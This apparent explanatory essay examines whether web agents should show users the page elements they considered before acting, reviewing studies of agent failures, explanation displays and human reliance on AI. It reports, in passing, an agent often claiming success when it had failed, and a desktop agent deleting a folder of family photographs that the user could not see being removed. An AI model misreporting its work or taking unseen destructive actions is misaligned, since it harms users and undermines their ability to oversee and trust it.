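# Showing users what an AI web agent considered before it acted

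## How a web agent reads a page and picks an action

A web agent is an AI model that operates websites for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as finding a one-way flight for two adults on a given date, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it has an answer or stops without one. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole computer, including desktop programs and files. Both run on large language models, most of which now accept images as well as text.

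Web agents often fail over small details. In one run on Booking.com, an agent that needed to add adults pressed the "+" beside Children. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people work with web agents, reports that the agent had worked out that it had to change the number of passengers but could not locate the right button. One proposal from the study is to show users which page elements the agent looked at or considered before each action, so that they can trace such mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not build or test this display. What it could reveal depends on how an agent reads a page and chooses an action.

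### From page to click

A web agent works in a loop. *WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) describes an early version in which software parses the page, a language model picks the next action, such as clicking the search button, and the cycle repeats on the resulting page. The loop has stayed the same since, and agents differ mainly in what the model receives at the start of each turn.

A web agent can receive a page in three forms. A screenshot is a picture of the part of the page on screen. The DOM (document object model) is the browser's tree of everything on the page, with a node for every heading, link, image and layout box. The accessibility tree is a leaner text version, also made by the browser, that gives each element's role, name and value, for example "button, Search". Many agents get a screenshot along with one of the two text forms, because each form leaves something out. Dong, Ma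 and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the DOM carries meanings that pixels can obscure, while screenshots keep visual relationships that accessibility trees lack. In the passenger panel on a booking site, for example, a screenshot shows that a "+" belongs to Adults because it sits on the same line as the word. In a text list, the same button can appear as a bare "+", some entries away from the label that distinguishes it from its neighbour.

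Pages are also very large compared with what a task needs. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) measured this on Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites that records every correct action. The average page had 2,473 DOM nodes. The median number of actions on a page during a task was 6, and 90% of cases had 13 or fewer. Each action targets one element, so a typical task touches at most six elements on a page, or about a quarter of one percent of its nodes. Many of those nodes are containers and text that nobody would click, so the share of usable controls touched must be higher, though still small.

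Agent builders therefore cut the page down before the model sees it. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) examines SeeAct, an agent in which a small ranking model keeps the 50 elements it scores as most relevant to the task. In SeeAct's default setting, the main model could still see a discarded button in the screenshot and plan to press it, but the next stage would have no matching option. Kwon and Lee's system instead divides the page into parts by purpose, such as site navigation or a product grid. The model picks the parts it needs and gets those in full, with a short description of the rest. With GPT-5.1 on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of common kinds of site, this reduced the page text from 6,116 to 4,302 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) per step and raised the success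 rate from 45.2% to 47.5%. Since the model can pick the wrong parts, it also has a "view_all" action that restores the whole page.

The model then needs a way to specify its target. Some systems draw a numbered mark on each interactive element, or list the elements with letters, and the model answers with a number or letter. In others, it gives a position in pixels. *MAG* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that also write instructions for users, presents the same screenshots in both styles, once with the action shown as a mark and once as a crosshair at a point. The choice affects which mistakes are possible, because a model that answers in pixels can press anywhere, including the blank space beside a button, while one that answers with marks can press only what the software has marked.

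The model usually outputs a rationale, meaning a sentence or more of written reasons, followed by an action. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes several runs in this form. In one, a hotel search on Orbitz, the agent explains why it should go straight to the named site and then issues a command to open its address. A few steps later it clicks at position (769, 356) to open a date picker, and then four times at (767, 357) to move the calendar forward to October. The commands don't record what else was on the page.

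Ordinary software does the clicking. The Booking.com agent ran on Magentic-UI, a research system for people and agents working together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's browsing component as a language model in a loop with one tool for each browser action. The component returns a list of what it did and a screenshot of the result. In the ReUseIt set-up, GPT-4o chose the actions and Playwright, a browser-automation library, performed them. The interface drew a rectangle around the target element and a dot where the cursor clicked, so a person watching could see what the agent had picked, but it did not mark the elements the agent had passed over.

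### The consideration set

A name for those other elements, the consideration set, comes from research on consumer choice. It means the options a chooser weighs, as opposed to all the options available. A supermarket may stock forty kinds of toothpaste, but a shopper compares only three or four before buying one. The idea is useful because it separates two reasons a brand can lose a sale. The shopper may have compared it with others and put it back, or may never have thought of it.

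For a web agent, the consideration set would be the page elements that the model weighed before acting. It is smaller than the page, and probably smaller than the model's input too. The input is easy to establish, since software can save whatever it sent to the model. It is harder to establish which elements the model weighed. By default, a language model turns the whole input into output through many layers of arithmetic rather than going through the buttons one at a time, and any element may contribute a little. Kwon and Lee's count of six covers elements acted on. The number weighed is somewhere between six and the number on the full page, and an ordinary log does not record it.

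Some agents produce an explicit shortlist. In the version of SeeAct that Röder and colleagues tested, software splits the page into four or five sections and the model reads each one separately. For each section, the prompt tells the model to name up to five elements it might use, describe what each does, and say whether it is relevant to the task. The model then proposes an action, or "None" if nothing in the section fits. A second prompt matches the proposal to a specific element, and a final prompt chooses among the proposals from the different sections. Across six models and three ways of presenting the page, the candidates at the planning stage included the correct element between 61% and 84% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and current ones would likely do better, but the results show that an agent can miss the correct element before it makes any choice. The shortlist is also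 text written by the model, and may not reflect what caused the click.

### Four ways to miss a button

When the agent presses the "+" beside Children, the user sees a wrong click. That error could have happened in at least four different ways, which need different fixes.

The "+" beside Adults may never have reached the model. The row could have been off screen, or a filter could have dropped it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, also describes agents that act on an out-of-date view because too much time passed between looking and clicking. To recognise that the button was missing from the model's input, a user needs the exact screenshot and list of elements the model received, because the live page has the button on it. The saved input can also change how a failure is judged. When Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away from two AI judges that had reviewed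 150 recorded failures, 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's changed.

The button may also have been in the input but made no difference. In that case, the Adults row was visible, but the agent would have pressed the same "+" had the row been blank. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists a mistake of this type called "observation neglect", in which an agent scrolls, searches or opens menus to find something already visible on the screen. Saved inputs would show that the button was present, but not whether it affected the action. For that, the user would need a measure of influence, such as whether the action changes when someone deletes the Adults row and reruns the step.

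The agent may instead have considered the right button and rejected it. For example, it might have misread the current count and concluded that the booking already had enough adults. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), another benchmark for computer-use agents, the "Linking" error category includes explicit rejection of a suitable candidate. Models can choose wrongly even when the right answer is among the options. In tests by Röder and colleagues, they chose correctly 73.1% of the time between two workable proposals and 56.0% of the time among four. For this kind of error, the user needs to see the candidates side by side, with a score or a reason for each. Highlighting both buttons would show that the agent had considered Adults, but not why the agent rejected it.

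Finally, the agent may choose the right button but click in the wrong place. For example, the model may intend to click the "+" for Adults but give a position in the row for Children. Awadallah and colleagues reserve the term "grounding error" for cases like this, where the target is correct but the coordinates do not land on it. Agents that don't use pixel coordinates can also miss. Li and Waldo found that SeeAct failed all 13 times it had to open a search result in their test shop, because it tried to click the large box around the link instead of the link itself. The user needs to see the intended target alongside the place where the click landed. Magentic-UI's rectangle and dot partly do this, but if the model named the wrong element, both will appear on Children and the user will see no mismatch.

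The published account of the Booking.com run does not show which of these happened, but it rules out a misunderstanding of the task, since the agent knew that it had to change the passenger number. One plausible explanation is that the agent could not tell apart two nearly identical "+" buttons in the same panel. Röder and colleagues sorted one model's errors by hand and attributed 20.3% of them to look-alike elements that the agent could not distinguish, often because the shortened page text gave too little detail. If so, the case falls between the categories, because the model received the button without the label that identified it. The user would need to see the text that came with each button, which a picture of the page with both buttons highlighted would not provide.

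### How often agents misread, misclick or misjudge

Researchers who study agent failures usually sort them by stage. In a perception error, the agent gets the screen wrong, for example by misreading text or overlooking an error message. In a grounding error, it chooses a sensible action, such as "press Search", but selects the wrong element or position. In a reasoning error, it reads the screen correctly but plans badly. *OSReward* (2026), which covers how other models check computer-use agents, adds memory errors, where an agent loses track of something it found earlier.

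Studies define these categories differently. Dong and colleagues would classify the Booking.com click as a grounding error because they count the selection of a wrong control as grounding. Awadallah and colleagues would do so only if the agent had meant to click the Adults button and missed. Under the definitions in *OSReward*, it could be a perception error if the agent had misread which "+" belonged to which row. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, although they do follow a pattern.

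Grounding, or locating the right element on the screen, looks like the main problem when the test isolates single steps or the agent is weak. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about individual screens and found that 78% of the wrong web answers it analysed from Gemini 3.1 Pro were grounding failures. That figure describes hard screens, not ordinary browsing, because the paper selected difficult questions and supplied wrong options close to the right one. The best model got 47.0% of the web questions right. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), which sets data-science tasks on a desktop, 97% to 98% of open-source agents' failures came from grounding, while stronger closed models such as GPT-5 also failed through bad code and bad reasoning. Part of that gap may come from the input, because the closed models in this analysis had an accessibility tree and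 the open ones had only screenshots.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the three-way split directly in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*. They ran agents on a purpose-built word processor and had both people and an AI rater assign causes to one agent's failed runs. The results below are shares of all runs on the ordinary versions of the interface.

| Rater | Perception | Grounding | Reasoning |
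|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12–15% | 33–38% | 26–33% |
| AI rater | 7–8% | 42–47% | 25–30% |

Both the human raters and the AI rater attributed more errors to grounding than to any other cause. The human raters attributed more errors to perception and fewer to grounding than the AI rater did, which suggests that even with the full record of a run, raters find it hard to tell whether an agent misread a button or misaimed at it.

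Over whole tasks, agents fail more often at planning and checking than at carrying out actions. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 failures from five web and desktop benchmarks and found that 122 were genuinely the agent's. They traced 39.3% of these to poor checking of results, 35.2% to planning, and 13.9% to execution and grounding together. Only nine runs failed because the agent picked the wrong control or position. The most common single fault was repeating an action that had no effect; one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. These diagnoses are somewhat uncertain, since the two AI judges agreed only moderately on causes (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) and people had to settle the disputed cases.

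Phone agents also fail more often at understanding and planning than at seeing the screen or pressing on it. In *ElderBench* (2026), a set of phone tasks for older adults, 36 of one agent's 63 failures came from misjudging what the user wanted or what the agent could do, 21 from planning and keeping track, and two from seeing and pressing. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) examined 1,287 steps from failed number tasks in a shopping app and found only one where an agent had misread the screen.

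Misplaced clicks still show up often when every error in a run is counted, as Awadallah and colleagues did. Dong and colleagues counted only the earliest error that decided the outcome. On the wider count, GPT-5.4 had a click that missed its target in 17.1% of the runs on one web benchmark and 31.0% on two others. In 2.5% to 7.1% of runs, it also aimed at something that was not on the screen, which highlighting page elements could not show. Taken together, the two sets of figures probably mean that capable agents still misclick fairly often but usually recover. If so, a display of considered elements would help explain many small slips, including the Booking.com click. It would help much less with the failures that end most runs, where the agent stops too early or keeps pressing a button that does nothing.

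## The case for showing users what the agent considered

The suggestion to show users what an agent considered comes from the closing discussion of *ReUseIt*, a paper mainly about getting web agents to repeat a task reliably. Liu and colleagues first watched people try to work out why an agent had failed, then built a system to prevent such failures and interviewed people who had examined its runs. One interviewee asked to see the options the agent had considered.

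### Diagnosing failures from a recording

The first study had six participants, all employees of a large company who used language models daily. Three described themselves as experts at advanced prompting. Each participant examined three failed runs on tasks such as searching for flights, homes or pets to adopt. For each run, they had the task description, a screen recording and the agent's plan as a list of steps. They explained aloud what had gone wrong, then edited the plan to help the agent do better next time.

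Each participant spent between 867 and 973 seconds finding the problems, or about five minutes per run. The agent's runs on these tasks averaged between 46 seconds and 2 minutes 38 seconds, so diagnosing a run took roughly two to six times as long as a typical run. Participants paused and replayed the recordings and switched between the video and the plan.

Most of the problems participants found were small. The agent skipped a filter, got stuck behind a pop-up, clicked on something irrelevant or never pressed the search button. A missing filter was easy to spot because participants could see on the page that it hadn't been applied. The causes of other problems were unclear even after careful viewing. One participant saw the agent click a search box with no effect and could not tell whether the website was at fault. Another could not explain why the agent had selected an article that the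 participant had never seen on the page.

The participants' edits to the plans raised the agent's success rate only slightly, from 68.1% to 73.5%, and took about as long as finding the problems had. Some participants were unsure how much detail the agent needed, and one said that doing the task by hand would have been quicker.

### Catching errors during the run

Liu and colleagues then built a system, also called ReUseIt, meant to spare users this work. The agent first attempts a task and up to three variations of it, five times each. The variations change a value such as the date, a category such as one-way or round-trip, or the website. A language model then reads the agent's messages from the failed attempts and turns each problem into a condition check, which states what must be true before or after a step. For the Booking.com mistake, a check might require the number of adults to match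 the request after the agent changes it. The model also extracts fallback actions, or instructions for retrying a step that often fails, from the successful attempts.

On later runs, the system takes a screenshot at each check and uses a model to judge whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent retries up to three times using the fallback actions. If the retries fail too, the user gets a message listing the step where the run failed, the reason, the behaviour that led to it and suggestions for helping.

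Liu and colleagues tested this on fifteen tasks from a public benchmark and their variations. The agent succeeded in 24.2% of runs with only the task description, 48.6% with a plan that Magentic-UI had learned from a successful run, and 70.1% with a ReUseIt workflow. These rates are approximate because GPT-4o judged the results, and a person who rechecked 45 of its verdicts agreed with 77.8% of them. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, and current models would succeed more often with only the task description.

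The fallback actions accounted for most of the improvement over the plan. When Liu and colleagues removed them and let the agent choose how to retry, success fell to 50.1%, barely above the plan's 48.6%. The agent tended to repeat its first mistake, so detecting an error helped little without a proven way to correct it.

Nine people then examined runs from all three set-ups. Four had been in the first study but now saw different tasks. The participants rated how well the agent's messages helped them understand problems and give guidance, and how little guidance the agent needed. For ReUseIt, 66.7% of the ratings were positive, compared with 40.7% for the Magentic-UI plan and 14.8% for the task description alone. Participants wrote 9 pieces of guidance for ReUseIt and 17 for each of the others. One participant said the checks showed where the agent was likely to fail, so there was no need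 to watch everything closely.

Some of this may be due to the agent succeeding more often, rather than to better messages. On the study's six tasks, the agent succeeded in 86.5% of runs with ReUseIt and 27.9% with the task description alone, and a successful run needs little explanation or guidance. The study also measured opinions and the amount of guidance, not whether participants had diagnosed the failures correctly.

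### The proposal

At the end of the session, the interviewer asked what other information or features would help people understand and reuse web agents. One participant wanted the system to show, during a run, what the agent had looked at or considered before acting. Another wanted to see its "inactions", the things it had not done.

In response to the first request, Liu and colleagues suggest highlighting the page elements that the agent considered at each step. They expect this would help users see how the agent chose an action and why it failed, for example because it missed an important button or gave too much weight to a less important link. When the agent doesn't act, they suggest showing the elements it evaluated together with a detailed written rationale. For complex tasks, they would offer a "research mode" that shows the elements considered alongside action logs. For simple tasks,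 where some participants cared more about reliability than explanation, the agent could run in the background and return a short result.

Liu and colleagues neither built nor tested this display. The evidence that people want it is two requests among nine participants, who were answering a question that invited suggestions. Other participants asked for other things, such as short summaries with details on demand and live commentary during the run.

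Highlights alone would not explain both failures in the example. An overlooked button would have no highlight, and users would learn from its absence only if they already knew that the button mattered. To understand why the agent misprioritised a link, users would also need to see a score.

As a precedent, Liu and colleagues point to research that visualises an AI model's attention. They cite *Attention Map-Guided Visual Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (An and Joe, 2022), which studies ResNet-50, an image classifier that assigns a label such as "bull mastiff" to a photograph. An and Joe used an existing technique, Grad-CAM, to estimate which regions of the photograph raised the score for that label, then passed the result through an extra attention module to pick out the most important ones.

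An and Joe evaluated the heat maps with automatic measures, without users or agents. For one measure, they gave the network only the highlighted part of each picture and recorded how far its score for the label fell. The average drop was 42.5%, compared with 44.4% for the best of the four older methods. ResNet-50 has no attention mechanism, so An and Joe added one to explain it, and their results are therefore weak evidence about the attention weights inside a language model. Their task was also easier, because a heat map that covers a dog's head is precise enough to explain the label "bull mastiff", while on Booking.com the map would have to distinguish two identical "+" buttons in the same small panel.

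### The argument step by step

Liu and colleagues' study and discussion suggest a five-step argument for the display, although the researchers do not set it out formally. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

1. Web agents often fail through small slips in operating a page. Most of the problems that participants found in the first study were of this kind. Across whole tasks, though, Dong and colleagues traced far more failures to planning and checking, so this step covers only some of the runs that users would want to understand.

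2. People find it hard to identify the cause from a recording. The six participants needed about five minutes per run and still had doubts. The sample is small, but these were experienced users of language models, and most people would probably find the task harder.

3. A recording shows what the agent did but not what it passed over. This follows from what a recording contains. The result of an omission is often visible, as with a missing filter, but the video cannot show whether the agent noticed the filter and decided against it.

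4. Software can mark correctly which elements the agent considered. Liu and colleagues provide no evidence for this, and the work on image classifiers does not supply it.

5. With such a display, people would find causes faster or more accurately, and could then correct the agent or judge when to trust it. Nobody in the study used one. The small gain from the participants' edited plans also suggests that finding the cause of a failure does not always lead to a working repair.

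The fourth step matters most, because an inaccurate display could do harm. Liu and colleagues report that trust can collapse when an agent misreports its behaviour, and one participant complained that the agent often claimed success when it had failed. Highlighting a button that played no part in the decision would mislead users in the same way. It could also lead them to fix the wrong thing, such as rewording an instruction when the button was missing from the model's input.

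The second step alone does not favour this display over others. ReUseIt's messages also help people find problems without watching the whole recording. They compare the page with what it should look like, which requires no knowledge of what the agent considered.

### What other users want to see

Other research confirms that people have trouble following what agents do, although most of the difficulty concerns actions and errors. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who were new to AI agents as they planned holidays, made slides and budgeted with the commercial agents Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Fourteen of them had at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise that anything had failed. Some blamed the website, their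 computer's security settings or themselves. A clear statement that the website had blocked the agent would have helped these users more than highlighted page elements.

The participants also disagreed about how much they wanted to see. Some asked for progress updates so they could supervise the agent, while others wanted only the finished result, and one called the amount of information overwhelming. People in both groups found the logs hard to read because long, uniform text buried the important events. Marking every considered element at every step could easily make this worse, which is a reason to show the marks only when a user asks about a particular step.

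Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 publicly reported incidents in which something went wrong between people and AI agents. They classified 38 as "limited visibility", meaning that users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do next. In one case, a user asked Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to tidy up files and could not see which ones it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A list of pending deletions would have been enough to warn that user. Wang and colleagues note that their counts describe which failures became public, not how often they happen. Their definition of limited visibility covers an agent's actions but not the options it weighed and rejected.

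### Asking "why" and "why not"

The request to see what an agent did not do has a long history in research on debugging, or finding faults in software. In the early 2000s, Ko and Myers's *Designing the Whyline* presented a tool for Alice, a programming environment for beginners, that let programmers ask "why did" and "why didn't" questions about a running program. Ko observed several groups of developers and found that they began with a question about the program's behaviour but had to answer it by guessing at causes. Participants in ReUseIt's first study had the same difficulty.

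*Debugging reinvented* (2008) describes the Whyline, a tool that replaces this guesswork with a menu of questions derived from the program's code and the record of its execution. The programmer selects a question, and the tool looks for the events that account for the answer. If a character in an animation failed to move, for example, the programmer could ask why, and the tool might trace the problem to a condition that was false when the program reached the instruction to move.

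Ko's *Debugging by Asking Questions About Program Output* reports that the Whyline prototype cut debugging time by a factor of eight. In a test on one task in *Debugging reinvented*, novices with the Whyline were twice as fast as experts without it. Ko also reports that a later version for Java helped developers locate faults significantly faster than a breakpoint debugger, which pauses a program at chosen lines. Research on software that reacts to its surroundings, such as automatic lighting, suggests that asking "why" and "why not" questions improves people's understanding, although some kinds of explanation help more than others.

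This work supports the last step of the argument, since people who get an accurate account of what caused a program's behaviour do find faults faster. It does not support the fourth step. The Whyline can answer a "why didn't" question because ordinary code contains explicit conditions, and software can record which of them held. A language model has no line of code that specifies when to skip the "+" beside Adults. Liu and colleagues cite a paper on automated planning to support explaining untaken actions, but planning software typically works from an explicit model of the available actions and their effects. That model can be used to work out what would have followed from a different choice, while a web agent's log cannot.

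The Whyline suggests a different display, in which the user could point to one element and ask why the agent did not use it. On Booking.com, the user would point to the "+" beside Adults. This would avoid covering the page in highlights of everything the agent considered. It suits a user who knows the right action, but someone who doesn't would still need to see the alternatives.

### Highlighting page elements in MIWA

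The closest existing test of highlighted elements comes from an older kind of web automation that runs fixed scripts. Krosnick and Oney (2021) argued that people who write such scripts need better tools for understanding what a script does to a website. The person writing a script has to specify which elements to click or copy, and a rule that works on one page may select the wrong elements on another.

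*MIWA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that writes a script from the user's demonstration of a task. If the user copies the phone numbers of the first two shops in a list, for example, MIWA generates a script that continues the pattern. It describes each step of the script in plain English. When the user hovers over an item in the description, such as "PHONE", MIWA highlights every matching element on the page. The user can also run the script one step at a time and correct earlier demonstrations.

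Chen and colleagues compared MIWA with Rousillon, a tool that displays scripts as visual blocks of code. Each of 24 computer science students completed one data-collection task with each tool, and the results favoured MIWA.

| Measure | MIWA | Rousillon |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion time | 3 min 58 s | 8 min 44 s |
| Average number of attempts | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Participants who finished | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
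| Confidence in the script (1 to 7) | 6.50 | 5.58 |

Participants rated the link between description and highlighted elements as the most useful feature, with 22 of 24 giving it one of the top two scores. One said it helped to see "what elements MIWA was considering", very close to the request in the ReUseIt study. Another felt confident because the highlighting showed which parts of the page the script was collecting.

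The highlights can also reveal an omission. If MIWA marks nine phone numbers in a list of ten, the user can see at once that the script will miss one. Liu and colleagues hope for this kind of benefit with web agents.

Chen and colleagues did not test the features separately, a limitation they acknowledge, so it is unclear how much the highlighting contributed to the faster times. Much of the difference may come from the ability to correct a demonstration. With Rousillon, 15 participants got stuck on editing errors and restarted, while MIWA's users could fix a single action and carry on.

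MIWA also has an advantage over web agents because its highlights always match what its script will act on. The software draws them using the same rule that the script uses to select elements. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the rectangle that Magentic-UI already draws around the element it is about to click. MIWA's highlights marked elements that the script had already selected, not alternatives it had evaluated and rejected, although the participant described them as elements the system was "considering".

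## The case for giving users results they can check

On a rival view, users rarely need to know what an agent considered, because they mostly want to know whether the result is right. In the Booking.com run, a line above the final button giving the number of adults and children would have let the user see the mistake at a glance. With highlighted page elements, the user would have had to step through the run and notice which button had no highlight. Designers who take this view would focus on results that are easy to check, a list of the agent's assumptions, and automatic tests such as ReUseIt's condition checks.

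The view draws on a theory of when explanations help people, and on a run of experiments in which they mostly did not.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) looks at experiments in which an AI recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves such decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Their example is an AI that says whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which are probably slow to solve although a proposed solution is quick to check.

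Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how an AI reached its answer but do not settle whether the answer is right. For example, an AI that judges film reviews may highlight the words that most influenced its verdict. If it calls a review positive and accurate highlights show that it relied on praise for the special effects, a reader may well agree, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. Sometimes the AI instead gives a bad reason for a correct answer, and the reader either rejects the answer or has to work it out from scratch.

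Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five results where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known.

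Even if software can correctly mark what an agent considered, showing this to users may not help them check the result. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what really produced an output. Fok and Weld hold that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than whether the user can verify the result. On Booking.com, a user who saw a perfectly faithful picture of the buttons the agent weighed would still be unsure about the booking. A plain summary of the booking would let the user check it, even without showing how the agent worked.

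### The cost of checking

People often accept an AI's output when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain this as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes no work but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier, and people should check more when a correct answer is worth more to them.

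Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 cells, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

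Participants overrelied on the AI about as much when it wrote out its route as a string of lefts and rights as when it gave no explanation. They overrelied less when it highlighted the route. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last experiment, participants gave up more pay for explanations when the mazes were harder, and more for highlights than for written directions.

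These results may not apply to highlighting page elements. The line exposed the error directly because everyone knows that a route cannot cross a wall, but no such obvious rule tells a user whether a highlighted "+" on a booking page is wrong. The simulated explanations were also perfect, and Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that highlights of influential words or image regions may work differently because they are only partial explanations. For a short web task, checking highlights at every step could easily take longer than doing the task by hand, and the theory predicts that people will not bother when it does.

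### What the older experiments found

Before 2020, many studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. They therefore chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally good: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people, with about 100 in each condition of the final study.

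On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations also brought no significant gain on book reviews or law questions. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell on beer reviews and law questions but rose on book reviews, where people could more easily spot its mistakes.

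One response is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button. When the AI was wrong, these obstacles cut the share who picked the ingredient it suggested from 64% to 48% and raised the share who picked the right one from 8% to 27%. People with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same meals, so the obstacles undid only part of the harm from the bad advice. Across all meals, including those the AI got right, the obstacles made no significant difference.

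Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

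Checking a booking is probably more like the bird photograph task, since most people can recognise a wrong date or passenger count. But about 85% of the pooled results came from choices among fixed options, and no participant in these experiments had to find out why an agent had failed partway through a task.

### Warranted trust

Supporters of both approaches want users' trust in an agent to be warranted, meaning that users rely on the agent more when it is more reliable and less when it is less reliable. Someone who accepts everything from a usually correct agent will do well on average, but their trust is not warranted in this sense because it would stay the same if the agent got worse.

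The common way to judge whether a person relied on an AI appropriately is to check whether they accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one. Fok and Weld object that this penalises people for bad luck. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would instead judge whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment according to which was more likely to be right, given what the person could know. An experienced photographer does this by leaving the camera on automatic exposure except in snow, where it tends to fail. A user of a web agent might likewise let it search for flights but always check the passenger numbers.

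A display can support warranted trust only if it looks different when the agent is likely to be wrong. If highlights look equally convincing on good and bad steps, they can change how much people trust the agent overall without helping them tell which steps are bad.

Showing people an AI's weaknesses can also make them trust it too little. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) trained people to debug an AI that detected fake hotel reviews. The trainees corrected the words it had highlighted, said whether its advice was right, and got feedback. The study had 234 participants, including a group without the training. The trainees' accuracy fell from 67% before the training to 63% afterwards. When they had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They became no better at rejecting its bad advice. The AI was right on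 8 of the 10 reviews both before and after the training, so the trainees had no good reason to rely on it less. A display that draws attention to every overlooked button could have a similar effect.

### Newer experiments with language models

Most of these experiments used classifiers or simulated AIs whose explanations were highlights or short texts. Language models write fluent reasons for almost anything, and studies since 2025 suggest the problem remains with them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources, which a reader can check, reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

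In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong. The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out an answer) persuade people without informing them, but their data support this only weakly. Their figures imply that participants accepted about 53% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 55% with the reasoning trace, 58% with an argument for the answer, and 47% with arguments for and against it. With 25 people per condition, differences of this size could be chance. Participants who saw the trace also judged more answers correctly overall than those who saw no explanation, 60.4% against 53.8%.

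People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. Participants preferred formats organised as plans or sub-problems but were better at finding errors in a simple sequence of steps. This is a reason to be cautious about the ReUseIt interviews, in which people asked to see what the agent had considered.

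Evidence is also weak for the alternative of having users examine an AI's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Those who first answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than those who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than those who answered no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate judgements than no questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report that listing requirements and assumptions in a computer-use agent's interface helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

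### What a finished result leaves out

The verifiability argument works best when a mistake is visible in the result, but a missed button may leave no visible sign. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent overlooks a button that shows more airlines. It returns a flight with the right date, route and number of passengers. Every detail in the summary is correct, and the user can find out that a cheaper flight exists only by repeating the search, which takes as much work as doing the task themselves.

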